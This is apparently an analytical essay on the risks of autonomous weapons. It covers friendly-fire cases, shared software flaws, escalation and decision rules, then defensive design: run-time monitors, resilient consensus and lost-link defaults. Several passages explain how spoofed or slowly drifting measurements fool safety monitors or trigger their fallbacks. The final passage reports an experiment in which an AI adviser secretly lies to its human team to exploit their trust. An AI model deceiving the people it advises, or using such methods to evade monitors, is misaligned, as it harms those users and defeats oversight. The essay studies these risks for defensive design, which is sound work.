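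The 2005 Defense Science Board review also proposed safe return corridors, in which batteries expect friendly aircraft. Planners must allow for the batteries' positions when they set these corridors. The Tornado followed the published speed and height for its return, but the people who wrote the procedure had not allowed for where the Patriots were. An opponent who learns of a corridor can also fly along it. Frequent changes to the corridor make this harder, but a battery that has lost its link may not receive them.

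Narrower classification criteria would reduce false alarms. The British board wanted criteria based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have, which is reasonable when intelligence is good. But with narrower criteria, the system may fail to recognise a missile nobody expected.

A shared picture of the airspace lets one unit correct another if the links between them work, but it can also spread an error, as happened with the F/A-18. Designers could reduce this risk by showing operators where each report came from, so they can tell whether two reports are based on separate observations. Ukraine's Delta system has a layer for tracking friendly drones, and operators also message neighbouring units with the time and direction of a flight. Both help only if soldiers in a trench have time to check them, and an enemy who intercepts such a message learns when to expect the drone.

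The main change the Defense Science Board wanted in Patriot itself was more human judgement. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that the system was not always right, added checks before firing and taught operators to question its classifications. But the Army had not substantially lengthened their training, which he still thought too short for such a complex job. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting faults in the type of combat system used on the *Gettysburg*, including an IFF problem found across the fleet. It has also started 15 training initiatives.

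None of this protects civilians on the ground, who carry no transponders. Their safety depends more on which targets commanders choose, how large a warhead they use, and whether anyone can check the area just before the weapon arrives.

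## High-regret outcomes and how to weigh them

In the friendly-fire incidents of 2003 and 2024, American crews fired a missile or two each time and then stopped. An autonomous weapon with a similar fault might go on firing. In its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), the Defense Science Board wanted the Department of Defense to deploy a system only if it could trust that this would not lead to "high-regret, unintended consequences", by which the Board presumably meant outcomes of this kind. It did not define "high-regret", and without a definition a commander cannot tell how large or how likely a loss must be before it outweighs the benefits.

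*Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”*, a note from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), says the Board did not consider catastrophic failure in any depth. The note gives no argument for this, but the missing definition lends it some support. The Board's 2012 task force had been blunter. FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* quotes its warnings that current designs could create "brittle platforms" and that more autonomous ones had new ways of failing, which had already contributed to friendly-fire deaths.

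### Damage potential

Scharre offered a more usable measure, damage potential, which is the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. It depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the failure lasts. A driverless car is less hazardous on a closed track than in a crowded street. An attentive person supervising a slow car can use a brake pedal to cut a failure short, but the pedal helps little if the person is inattentive and the car is on a motorway. For a weapon, damage potential also depends on its rate of fire, the ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

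In the simplest case,

Wrong shots = time until correction ÷ time between shots, up to the number of shots in the magazine

If a battery fires every 10 seconds and its crew needs 60 seconds to notice the fault and stop it, it fires 6 wrong shots. If nobody can stop it, it fires all 16 rounds in its magazine. Ten such batteries with the same flaw fire 160. If a person has to approve each shot, the number may be as low as 1, provided the crew recognises the first mistake before approving a second. These figures are upper limits for the assumed rates, because a battery also needs enough wrong targets within range.

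The time until correction is hard to predict, because people usually have to understand a failure before they can stop it. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. In eight minutes, the battery in the example could fire 48 times if it had enough missiles. A crew that can cut the power to a launcher is better placed than the reactor's operators, who had to keep cooling the core after the reaction had stopped. A crew supervising the launcher by radio may not be able to cut its power.

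Scharre compared four weapons that could all use the same seeker to find enemy radars. Two existed when he wrote, and the two drones were hypothetical. If the seeker began to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars, the consequences would differ greatly:

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Likely extent of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | An operator, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong target near the intended one |
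| Harpy loitering munition | The weapon | Over 2.5 hours | One wrong target anywhere in a wide area |
| Drone that needs approval | An operator, for each strike | Many hours | One wrong strike before the operator stops the rest |
| Fully autonomous drone | The drone | Perhaps 8–24 hours | As many wrong targets as it has missiles |

Operators who see one Harpy go wrong can stop launching more, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air. More accurate software would make errors less likely in every row, but it would not change how much harm the weapon could do after one.

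### Shared flaws and mass fratricide

Scharre's greatest concern was mass fratricide, in which many weapons attack their own side at once. This could happen because copies of a weapon share the same software flaws, whereas he thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield would all make the same mistake.

Eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems together when they crossed the International Date Line. The designers knew about the line, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft, even though no shooting was involved.

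The average loss does not reveal this danger, as with a jammer that stops every drone at once. If ten batteries each have a 1% chance of failing during a campaign, and each empties its 16-shot magazine when it fails, the average loss is the same whether their flaws are independent or all ten share one flaw that appears everywhere at once.

| | Independent flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one battery fails | 9.6% | 1% |
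| Wrong shots when this happens | Usually 16 | 160 |
| Average wrong shots per campaign | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The shared flaw appears much less often, so a clean record gives less reassurance about it. With independent flaws, commanders can also learn from the first failure and suspend the other nine batteries, which they can't do when all ten fail together. The 1% also assumes that no opponent is trying to trigger the flaw.

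People's mistakes are not entirely independent either. The Patriot crews of 2003 had practised the same drills and learned to trust the system in the same way. But a crew that hears about a bad shot elsewhere can become more careful straight away, while copies of the same software will repeat the error until somebody changes them or switches them off.

A weapon could also cause serious trouble without hitting anything. Scharre credited John Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, with comparing an armed machine that ignores commands to a mad guard dog. Its own forces would have to stay out of the area, as if they had accidentally mined it.

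### Are such accidents inevitable?

Scharre based his pessimism partly on the theory of "normal accidents", which Charles Perrow developed from cases such as Three Mile Island. The theory concerns systems that are both complex, so that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before people can intervene.

At Three Mile Island, a leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but somebody had left a valve closed, which blocked their water. A repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened correctly and then failed to close, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. Each fault was minor and preventable, but nobody had anticipated the combination.

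Autonomous weapons can contain many hidden faults. According to figures Scharre cited, the software industry averages 15–50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has in some cases reduced this to 0.1–0.5. Even at the lower rates, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines of code would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would probably be harmless by themselves.

Perrow concluded that in such systems accidents will happen if people operate them for long enough. This is less informative than it sounds. If the chance of an accident is p each year, the chance of at least one in n years is

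1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of an accident each year is fixed at p, the chance of at least one accident approaches 100% over time for any p above zero. With a 1-in-100 chance each year, an accident becomes more likely than not after 69 years, but with a 1-in-100,000 chance, it takes about 69,000 years. "Inevitable" could therefore describe either an urgent danger or a negligible one, so the practical question is how high the yearly chance is.

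Organisations can badly misjudge that rate. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Scharre noted that *Columbia* was lost fewer than 100 flights later. The chance of at least one loss in 100 flights is 63% on the engineers' estimate and 0.1% on the managers'. One accident is not enough to establish a precise rate, but it makes the managers' figure very hard to believe.

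The best evidence that accidents are not inevitable comes from American submarines. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 of them to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict controls on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, which the programme had not certified. Scharre accepted that careful organisations can reduce accidents this much, but he doubted that many countries, and the different branches of their armed forces, would all be so careful with autonomous weapons. Even nuclear weapons have not always been handled so carefully. In 2007 the crew of an American B-52 bomber flew six of them between two bases without knowing they were aboard.

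SUBSAFE also had an easier task in one respect, because it guarded against accidents at sea rather than an opponent who adapts to precautions. With such an opponent, a low accident rate in peacetime may not last into a war.

### Escalation and the false alarm of 1983

An autonomous weapon may also hit a legitimate enemy target when the weapon's owners do not want to fight. Scharre pointed out that launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, since nobody can recall it, but a reusable drone can patrol before a war has begun. If the drone chooses its own targets, whether fighting starts may in effect depend on its software.

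Leys illustrated the danger with the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Its officers had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, the temperature aboard had reached 45°C, and they had authority to fire nuclear torpedoes without asking Moscow. Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, refused to consent to firing because he did not believe the ships were attacking, but a program might have treated the explosions as an attack.

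But the crew's exhaustion and fear were also part of the danger, and a machine has neither. Leys argued that with the right rules, autonomous weapons might make unintended escalation less likely. A government could, for instance, forbid an uncrewed submarine from firing first even if that meant losing it. Sailors who expected to die might not obey such an order. This advantage depends on the software correctly applying the rule in a situation its designers may not have foreseen.

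Scharre's main example of a person preventing disaster is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Doctrine required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack. He judged that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had in fact registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. A program would have reached the same conclusion as Petrov only if its designers had thought to make it treat such a small attack as implausible.

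The Petrov case is a weaker comparison for autonomous weapons than it first appears. The Soviet system could only give a warning. Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and nobody knows how they would have responded. He also had minutes to think, whereas a missile defence crew may have seconds. And he prevented the false report by departing from doctrine, so a more obedient officer might have made it.

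A longer record doesn't settle how reliable people are in this role. Scharre cited a study by Chatham House, a British policy institute, that listed 13 nuclear near misses from 1962 to 2002. None ended in the use of a nuclear weapon. But if these were 13 independent and comparable tests of human judgement, a failure rate as high as about 21% would be compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

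An opponent could also have exploited Petrov's reasoning by opening with a small attack. In 1995 Russian radar detected a single Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. One missile made no sense as a full attack, but it could have been an attempt to blind Russia's satellites before a larger attack. President Yeltsin had the nuclear briefcase in front of him and discussed a response with his commanders before they identified the rocket as harmless.

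### The flash crash

Scharre used the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 to show how competing machines can produce a result that none of their owners wants. The Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. According to the first official report, an automated program had completed a large sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and high-frequency trading programs had reacted and driven prices down further. Researchers have since disputed that explanation, and several causes probably combined. Scharre thought it clear that automated trading had at least made the crash worse.

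He feared a similar "flash war", in which the autonomous weapons of two countries respond to each other faster than either government can intervene. Neither side would know the other's programs, so nobody could test beforehand how they would interact.

Scharre pointed out that nobody can impose a pause on two armies the way regulators can on a stock market. Regulators responded to the crash with "circuit breakers" that stop trading when a price falls too fast, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Shares also recovered most of their losses on the day of the crash, but deaths in war can't be reversed.

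Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs interact constantly and can place thousands of orders in seconds, whereas missiles take time to arrive and launchers run out of them. A chain reaction would also require both countries to keep autonomous weapons within reach of each other and let them return fire without human approval. The comparison probably fits cyber operations best, since they can run at software speed, and ground robots worst.

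### Regret as a rule for decisions

Decision theory gives regret an exact meaning, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1951:

Regret = best result available in the situation − result of the option chosen

Regret in this sense differs from loss, because a terrible outcome involves no regret if every other option would have been at least as bad. An outcome would be high-regret if another available choice would have done much better. The Defense Science Board may not have meant the term this way, but this definition would give commanders something they could calculate.

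Imagine a commander who can let a machine act autonomously or require a person to approve each action. The numbers below combine military benefit and harm on one scale, and they are purely illustrative:

| | Result if unopposed | Result if opposed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous use | 10 | −40 | 35 |
| Human approval | 6 | −5 | 4 |

Human approval does 4 points worse than autonomy if nobody interferes and 35 points better if an opponent does. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is human approval.

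Expected value weighs each result by its probability instead. If the chance of opposition is q, autonomous use yields 10 − 50q on average and human approval yields 6 − 11q.

| Chance of opposition | Autonomous use | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.0 | 3.8 |

The two options are equally good when the chance is about 10.3%. A commander who is confident that the chance is 1% should use the machine autonomously, because requiring approval would lose 3.6 points per mission on average. If the commander can say only that the chance is between 5% and 20%, expected value doesn't clearly favor either option, and minimax regret becomes more attractive.

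The opponent also influences the chance of opposition. Suppose that he loses 20 points by interfering and gains whatever the commander loses. Against the autonomous machine he gains 50, because the commander's result falls from 10 to −40, so interfering is worthwhile. Against the supervised machine he would gain only 11, so he leaves it alone. If he can interfere at will, the commander is choosing between −40 with the autonomous machine and 6 with the supervised one. An estimate of q from missions with human approval, though accurate for those missions, would have been useless for deciding whether to remove the person.

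Minimax regret has two serious weaknesses. It ignores probability, so it still selects human approval when the chance of opposition is one in a million. Its choice can also depend on options that nobody should choose. If a reckless plan that yields 50 if unopposed and −100 if opposed is added, human approval falls 44 points short of the best unopposed result, and autonomous use falls 40 short. The largest regrets become 40 for autonomous use, 44 for approval and 95 for the reckless plan, so the rule switches to autonomous use even though neither original option has changed.

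Regret seems more useful as a check on expected value than as a replacement for it. If the two lead to different choices, the commander should find out how much the result depends on the assumed chance of opposition, and whether the opponent can raise that chance.

### How large the real risk is

In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper for the American research organisation CNA, Lewis (2018) was less worried than Scharre. He examined four common concerns: that AI will destroy the world, that lethal autonomy is unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for what the weapons do, and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. He concluded that the real risk of these concerns leading to outcomes such as civilian deaths and fratricide was low. Some assumed a human-like general intelligence, which he considered a distant prospect. Others overlooked the wider process armed forces follow when using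 weapons, including planning, rules of engagement, training and legal review.

His best evidence for the value of that process came from Afghanistan. Analysts studied several hundred incidents to find out why international forces were killing civilians. Commanders then changed their tactics and guidance, partly so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Over time, the forces caused fewer civilian casualties.

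Lewis's conclusion does not directly contradict Scharre's, because the four concerns did not include a flaw shared by a whole fleet. Lewis also described fratricide and attacks on civilians as serious and immediate risks. He warned that autonomous systems might have no operator to override a mistake, and that lost communications could lead to accidental escalation. He wanted armed forces to concentrate on such practical problems. To warn against misplaced effort, he cited the oil company BP, which, three years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, required staff to put lids on their coffee cups while walking.

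The remaining dispute is whether the process around a weapon can limit a failure in time. The improvements in Afghanistan followed many separate incidents, and one shortcoming in the commander's directive had persisted through four earlier versions. By contrast, a battery that fires every 10 seconds empties a magazine of 16 in under three minutes. Lewis's argument is therefore convincing for planned strikes, where people have hours to check a target, and for mistakes that recur slowly enough to study, but Scharre's is more convincing for large numbers of fast, identical weapons. Neither had combat records of such fleets from which to estimate the risk.

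Their difference also affects what counts as safe enough. Lewis discussed an ethical standard that a machine should pose no more risk to civilians than a human soldier would. This is a sensible minimum, but as the example of the ten batteries shows, an average can hide a small chance of a very large disaster. A machine could meet the standard on average and still have a worst case that an army could not tolerate.

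### The cost of not deploying

Refusing to use autonomy can be a high-regret decision too. The Defense Science Board wanted faster adoption because it expected autonomy to keep soldiers out of danger and speed up urgent decisions. It warned that too little trust in a system leads to misuse, just as too much does. Lewis thought AI might help soldiers avoid mistaking civilians for fighters, or notice that civilians had entered a target area. He added that a country might even have a legal duty to use a system if it could show that the system reduced the danger to civilians.

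The case for autonomy is clearest in missile defence. Suppose that 12 missiles arrive over one minute, that a battery needs 5 seconds for each interception, and that every shot hits. The battery can stop all 12 if it acts automatically, but only 4 if human approval adds 10 seconds to each interception. According to Scharre, at least 30 countries had defences by 2016 that could fire automatically under human supervision, mainly because such attacks could overwhelm human operators.

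He saw much less need for weapons that attack with no human supervision. Their main advantage is that they can strike new targets when communications have failed, but short-range, jam-resistant links might let a person in a nearby vehicle approve each attack. The heavy jamming in Ukraine suggests that such links will not always work, so the need may be greater than he expected. He argued that the need should be very strong before a country accepts the risk.

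The decision rules treat this loss differently. Suppose the commander in the earlier example can also leave the machine at base, for a result of 0 whether or not an opponent is present. A commander who looks only at the worst result will always leave it there, since 0 is better than −5 or −40. A commander who uses minimax regret will still choose human approval, because that rule also counts the benefit given up. The largest regret is 5 for human approval, 10 for staying at base and 40 for autonomous use.

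If waiting for approval meant losing the base, as it could for a missile defence, human approval under attack might score −60 instead of −5. Autonomous use, at 10 and −40, would then be better in both situations, and no sensible decision rule would favour approval.

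## Designing systems that fail with limited harm

When an autonomous system is worth using despite its risks, as in the missile-defence example, designers can still limit how much a single failure costs. In the simplest terms,

Expected harm = chance that an attack succeeds × harm if it succeeds

Authentication, better recognition and most other defences reduce the chance that a system will fail. That chance depends on an opponent who adapts, so no estimate of it stays reliable for long. Designers have more control over how much harm a failure can cause. For example, a launcher loaded with four missiles can fire at most four, however badly an opponent has deceived it.

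### Threat models

A threat model is a written statement of the opponents that a design has to withstand. It sets out who they are, what they can reach, what they want and what they can spend. In the formula for contested risk, these answers determine the set A of actions open to the opponent. A drone that watches a border might face two very different opponents:

| | Smugglers | A hostile army |
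|---|---|---|
| Can reach | The control link | The control link, satellite navigation signals, captured drones and perhaps suppliers |
| Want | Ten minutes unobserved | An intact drone to study |
| Can spend | A few thousand dollars | Years of specialists' work |

If a drone flies home whenever it loses its link, smugglers can use a jammer to send it away, but an army trying to capture it will probably fail. If the drone lands at once, the army may be able to collect it. No single rule is best against both opponents, so the designers have to decide which one matters more.

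A threat model can also leave out a whole type of attack. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) gives an example from mobile phone networks, where software adjusts the network according to measurements that handsets send. An attacker can use a handset to create bad radio conditions and then report them truthfully. The report passes every cryptographic check because nobody has forged anything. A designer who listed only false messages as threats would have missed this attack.

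### Handing control to a simpler program

The Defense Science Board wanted to catch machines that are leaving their operating envelope. Designers can do this with run-time assurance, in which a separate program monitors the machine and takes over when necessary.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot lost consciousness in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. A ground-collision system then detected the danger, levelled the wings and pulled up, saving the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

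The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to software. A main controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, normally runs the machine. A simple backup controller can do little more than keep it safe, and a monitor decides when to switch between them. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup, and they don't have to do it again when the main controller changes. This saves a lot of work. Commercial aviation's standard for the most serious failures is about one in a billion flight hours, and by the rule of three, demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours.

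The monitor has to switch before the machine breaks a safety rule. Hobbs and colleagues gave the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the backup can keep the machine safe from there onwards. For a machine approaching a boundary at speed v, with braking deceleration a and a check every Δt seconds,

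Switching distance = v² / 2a + v × Δt

A drone that flies at 20 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and checks its position every half second needs 40 m to stop and may cover another 10 m between checks. The monitor should therefore switch at 50 m.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller, and only if the monitor and backup run correctly. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the monitor and backup on a separate processor, so that malicious software in the main controller cannot alter them. This separation doesn't help if the monitor receives false measurements.

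Spoofing can make the same drone stop in the wrong place even when both programs work as designed. If the drone appears 60 m farther inside the boundary than it is, the monitor switches to the backup when the drone is already 10–20 m outside, and the drone comes to rest 50–60 m outside. If it appears 60 m too close to the boundary, the backup stops it 60–70 m short of the boundary, and an opponent can keep it out of a strip it should be watching.

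### How many false measurements a monitor can tolerate

If three sensors measure the same height and at most one is false, the two that agree are right, ignoring ordinary measurement error. If there are only two sensors and they disagree, nobody can tell which is false. Al-Eryani proved more generally that a Simplex monitor can withstand an opponent who controls q measurements only if it can still compute what it needs after losing any 2q of them.

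If it can't, the opponent can make a safe situation and an unsafe one produce identical measurements. Any monitor, even one with unlimited computing power, will then either interrupt a safe mission or miss a dangerous one. This half of the proof holds however noisy the measurements are, but the other half, which shows that the condition is sufficient, assumes that they contain no noise.

Designers can make the condition easier to meet in two ways. They can have the monitor check only whether the machine is safe, which may take fewer measurements than describing its state completely. In Al-Eryani's example network, this raised the number of corrupted measurements the monitor could tolerate from one to two or three, depending on the safety rule. Designers can also add measurements that the opponent can't reach. If those are enough by themselves, falsifying all the others has no effect. In the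 same network, three such measurements raised the tolerable number from two to six. These are mathematical results for one modelled network, but they suggest that a well-protected sensor may be more useful than several exposed ones.

A monitor that can't identify the true state can still act on the worst state that fits its measurements. If the drone's position estimate could be wrong by up to 60 m, the monitor would hand over control 110 m from the boundary instead of 50 m. The drone would then stay inside the boundary, but it could seldom use the extra 60 m strip. An opponent who can push or lure the drone close to the switching point can still force the switch.

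### False alarms and small deceptions

Most monitors compare independent estimates of the same thing and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. Suppose a drone compares its satellite position with one from a camera every second, and that ordinary errors make the two differ with a standard deviation of 2 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are independent from one second to the next, the choice of threshold has these effects:

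| Threshold | False alarms from ordinary errors | Chance of detecting a false 4 m shift within a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | About 10 an hour | Over 99.9% |
| 8 m | One every 4 hours or so | 75% |
| 10 m | One every 480 hours or so | 8% |

*Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) advises designers to use the smallest possible threshold, because this leaves the least room for a hidden attack. That is good advice against an opponent who wants to stay hidden, but a low threshold would help one who wants to stop the mission, since adding 6 m to the satellite position would trip the 6 m alarm within a few seconds.

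The harm from a false alarm depends on what the machine does next. According to *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024), the open-source drone autopilot ArduPilot compares its sensor readings with predicted values and switches to landing if they differ too much for more than one second. Landing is a reasonable response to a broken sensor over a field, but over enemy territory, anyone who can cause a lasting discrepancy may be able to bring the drone down intact.

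Published experiments show that comparing sources can work well if the opponent controls only one of them. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023) reports a test in which a drone followed a ground vehicle while an attacker falsified only the camera images. A detector caught a 0.4 m deviation 79% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But at that false-alarm rate, a monitor that ended the mission at the first alarm would do so about once every 100 checks even without an attack. Slower, better-planned deception is harder to catch. In *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature* (2024), an attack on a drone that was supposed to hold its position moved it an average of 17.7 m before the detectors raised an alarm.

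A graded response makes the threshold easier to choose. After a brief discrepancy, the drone might slow down, stop relying on the satellite signal and disable its weapon. It might abandon the mission only if the discrepancy continued. Designers can set a low threshold if most false alarms delay the mission by only a few seconds.

### Reaching agreement when some members are compromised

Groups of robots often have to agree on a number, such as a common heading or the position of a target. In the usual method, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours'. One robot that never changes its value can pull all the others to that value.

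LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a modified rule called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). The designers choose F, the number of compromised neighbours to allow for. At each step, a robot then

1. collects its neighbours' values and sorts them;
2. discards the F largest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F;
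3. does the same with the smallest of those below its own value;
4. averages what remains, including its own value.

Suppose a robot's own value is 11, its neighbours report 10, 11, 12 and 90, and F is 1. The plain average is (11 + 10 + 11 + 12 + 90) / 5 = 26.8. Under W-MSR, the robot discards the highest value, 90, and the lowest, 10, so the average is (11 + 11 + 12) / 3 = 11.3. The robot loses an honest value, the 10, but it doesn't need to identify the compromised neighbour.

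The false neighbour would have gained nothing by reporting 9,000 instead of 90. Any false value of 12 or more leads to 11.3, and any value of 10 or less leads to 10.7, so its influence in this step is limited to that range. If two of the four neighbours are compromised and report 90, but the robot still allows for only one, it averages 11, 11 and 90 and gets 37.3. The rule therefore limits the harm only if the threat model that supplied F allowed for enough compromised neighbours.

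The rule also needs enough links between robots. LeBlanc and colleagues showed this with eight robots in two groups of four, where each robot hears everyone in its own group and two robots in the other. If one group starts at 10 and the other at 20, and F is 2, every robot discards both values from the other group, so the groups never agree even though no robot is compromised.

LeBlanc and colleagues proved exactly which fixed networks work when up to F robots in the whole team are compromised and each sends the same value to all its neighbours. For every two non-overlapping groups of robots, either all the robots in one group must have at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group, or at least F + 1 robots across the two groups must have that many neighbours outside their own group. Networks that meet this condition are called (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. A robot needs F + 1 outside neighbours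 because it may discard the values from F of them, and the groups need F + 1 such robots because F may be compromised.

Ten robots that can all hear one another can tolerate up to four compromised members under this rule. Checking a sparser network is laborious because the number of pairs of groups grows fast, from about 2.4 million for 14 robots to about 100 trillion for 30. Designers can avoid the check by starting with a small network known to be robust and giving each robot they add at least 2F + 1 incoming links from existing members.

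Jamming can undo this work by cutting links between robots. If each robot loses one incoming link, the network may tolerate one fewer compromised robot, so designers need spare links as well as spare robots. Short interruptions do less damage. In a simulation with 14 robots, one of them compromised, LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half the links in nine of every ten steps. The other 13 robots still reached agreement, but more slowly.

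Under this guarantee, a compromised robot can still steer the group to any value within the range of the honest robots' starting values. This does little harm if those values lie between 10 and 12, but if the robots' estimates of a target's position differ by 500 m, the opponent can choose any point in between. A compromised robot may also send different values to different neighbours if it uses separate links rather than a single broadcast. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives a stronger condition that is sufficient in that case: in any two separate groups, at least one robot must have 2F + 1 neighbours outside its own group.

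*Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020) shows that an opponent who moves from one robot to another can easily defeat rules built for a fixed set of compromised robots. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) adds that the network conditions may be hard to meet in practice. W-MSR seems best suited to teams that stay close together and can all broadcast to each other, and less suited to drones spread thinly across a jammed front.

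### What to do when contact is lost

Each of the four usual default actions for a machine that loses contact gives an opponent something:

| Default | What it protects | What it gives an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The mission | A machine that nobody can call off or correct |
| Wait | The chance to restore contact | An easy target, and a delay that lasts as long as the jamming |
| Return | The machine | An end to the mission, and perhaps the way to the base |
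| Disarm | People nearby | A weapon that jamming alone can neutralise |

Designers can combine these choices, for example by having a drone wait before it returns. Suppose drones lose contact on 100 of 1,000 ordinary missions, and the link comes back within 30 seconds on 90 of those 100. Drones that return at once would abandon all 100 missions, while drones that wait 30 seconds first would abandon only 10. An opponent can jam for longer than that, so waiting is mainly a defence against ordinary faults, and it is a poor choice within range of enemy guns.

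Decisions about an armed machine's weapon should be separate from decisions about its movement. A drone that loses contact with its operator can keep flying its route and taking pictures with its weapon disabled, then enable the weapon when contact returns. Jamming can then stop an attack but can't cause a wrong one. This is a reasonable default where civilians or friendly forces are near. But it would defeat the purpose of the terminal guidance that Ukrainian drones use in jammed areas, and a missile defence that disarmed when jammed would leave its base open to attack. In those cases, the operator can authorise fire on a particular target, or against attacks from a particular direction, before contact is lost.

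### Limits on time, area, targets and ammunition

Limits set before launch still apply when nobody can reach the machine. But they rely on different information, and an opponent can falsify some of it:

| Limit | What it relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | A clock | The machine takes the time from a false satellite signal |
| Area | The machine's position | Spoofing puts the machine outside the area while it appears to be inside |
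| Class of target | Recognition software | A decoy or disguise produces the wrong label |
| Ammunition | The number of rounds loaded | It cannot be exceeded, but an opponent can provoke the machine into wasting it |

The limits that depend least on outside information are therefore the most reliable. A time limit is less precise than an area limit, but it can serve as a backup when spoofing defeats the area limit. In still air, a drone that flies at 30 m/s for 20 minutes can't get more than 36 km from its launch point, even if its navigation system is wrong. Halving the time halves this distance and reduces the area within reach to a quarter, from about 4,100 km² to 1,000 km². The clock should run independently once the drone is in the air, and it would be safer on a separate processor, like the monitor in *S3A*.

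Limiting an autonomous system to certain classes of target prevents more harm when those classes are hard to imitate. "Ships longer than 100 m" is a better limit than "active radars", because anyone can make a school look like a valid target by putting a radar transmitter on its roof.

Ammunition limits cap the damage from a flaw shared by a whole fleet. In the earlier example, ten batteries with the same flaw each fired all 16 of their missiles, 160 in total. If each battery had been required to stop after four shots until an operator released four more, they would have fired 40 before anyone intervened.

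Such a cap can lead to deaths in a real attack. In the earlier missile-defence example, a battery stopped all 12 missiles when it acted automatically, but only four when a person had to approve each shot. With a cap of four shots, and an operator who takes 10 seconds to release each further batch, it would stop eight. If the operator releases the next four shots before the battery has used the first four, the battery loses no time. The cap is a good compromise if the crew is alert, and it also makes them look again at what the battery is shooting at.

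### What a human supervisor adds and loses

A supervisor often knows things the machine cannot sense, such as that a ceasefire began an hour ago or that a friendly unit has reported moving into the area. A supervisor can also refuse an action that satisfies every rule but makes no sense, as Petrov did in 1983. This ability is probably the strongest reason to keep a person involved.

The most obvious limit on human approval is the operator's speed. An operator who needs 15 seconds to check a request can handle four a minute. If 12 drones each send one every two minutes, six arrive a minute. After ten minutes, 20 are waiting, and the newest will wait five minutes for an answer. An opponent can lengthen the queue with decoys. The operator will then be tempted to approve requests without checking them.

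The harm done by an overloaded operator or a lost link therefore depends on the rule for unanswered requests. If the machine holds fire until it gets an answer, these problems lead to missed opportunities, but they get people killed if it fires unless somebody stops it.

Over-trust weakens supervision even when supervisors have time to intervene, as the Patriot crews showed. The remedy includes training and giving supervisors information that doesn't come from the machine. Al-Eryani proved that a monitor that relies only on software agents' own messages can't be guaranteed to withstand even one compromised source, because it has nothing outside the opponent's reach to check the messages against. A person who sees the situation only through the machine's display is in much the same position, although the proof concerns software. A second camera, or a radio call to troops who can see the target,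 may protect civilians better than more time spent looking at the same screen.

### Experiments on teams under attack

An experiment suggests that supervisors learn to distrust a hostile machine, but too slowly. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 75 university students played a trivia game in teams of three, with an AI adviser. After each question, the players discussed their answers and divided points among themselves and the adviser according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to those who were right, and everyone then learned the correct answer.

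For the first 10 rounds, the adviser was right 75% of the time. For the last 15, it secretly worked against the team. Software predicted how each answer would affect the players' trust and chose when to lie. When the adviser lied, it backed the player with the best record so far, if that player was wrong that round.

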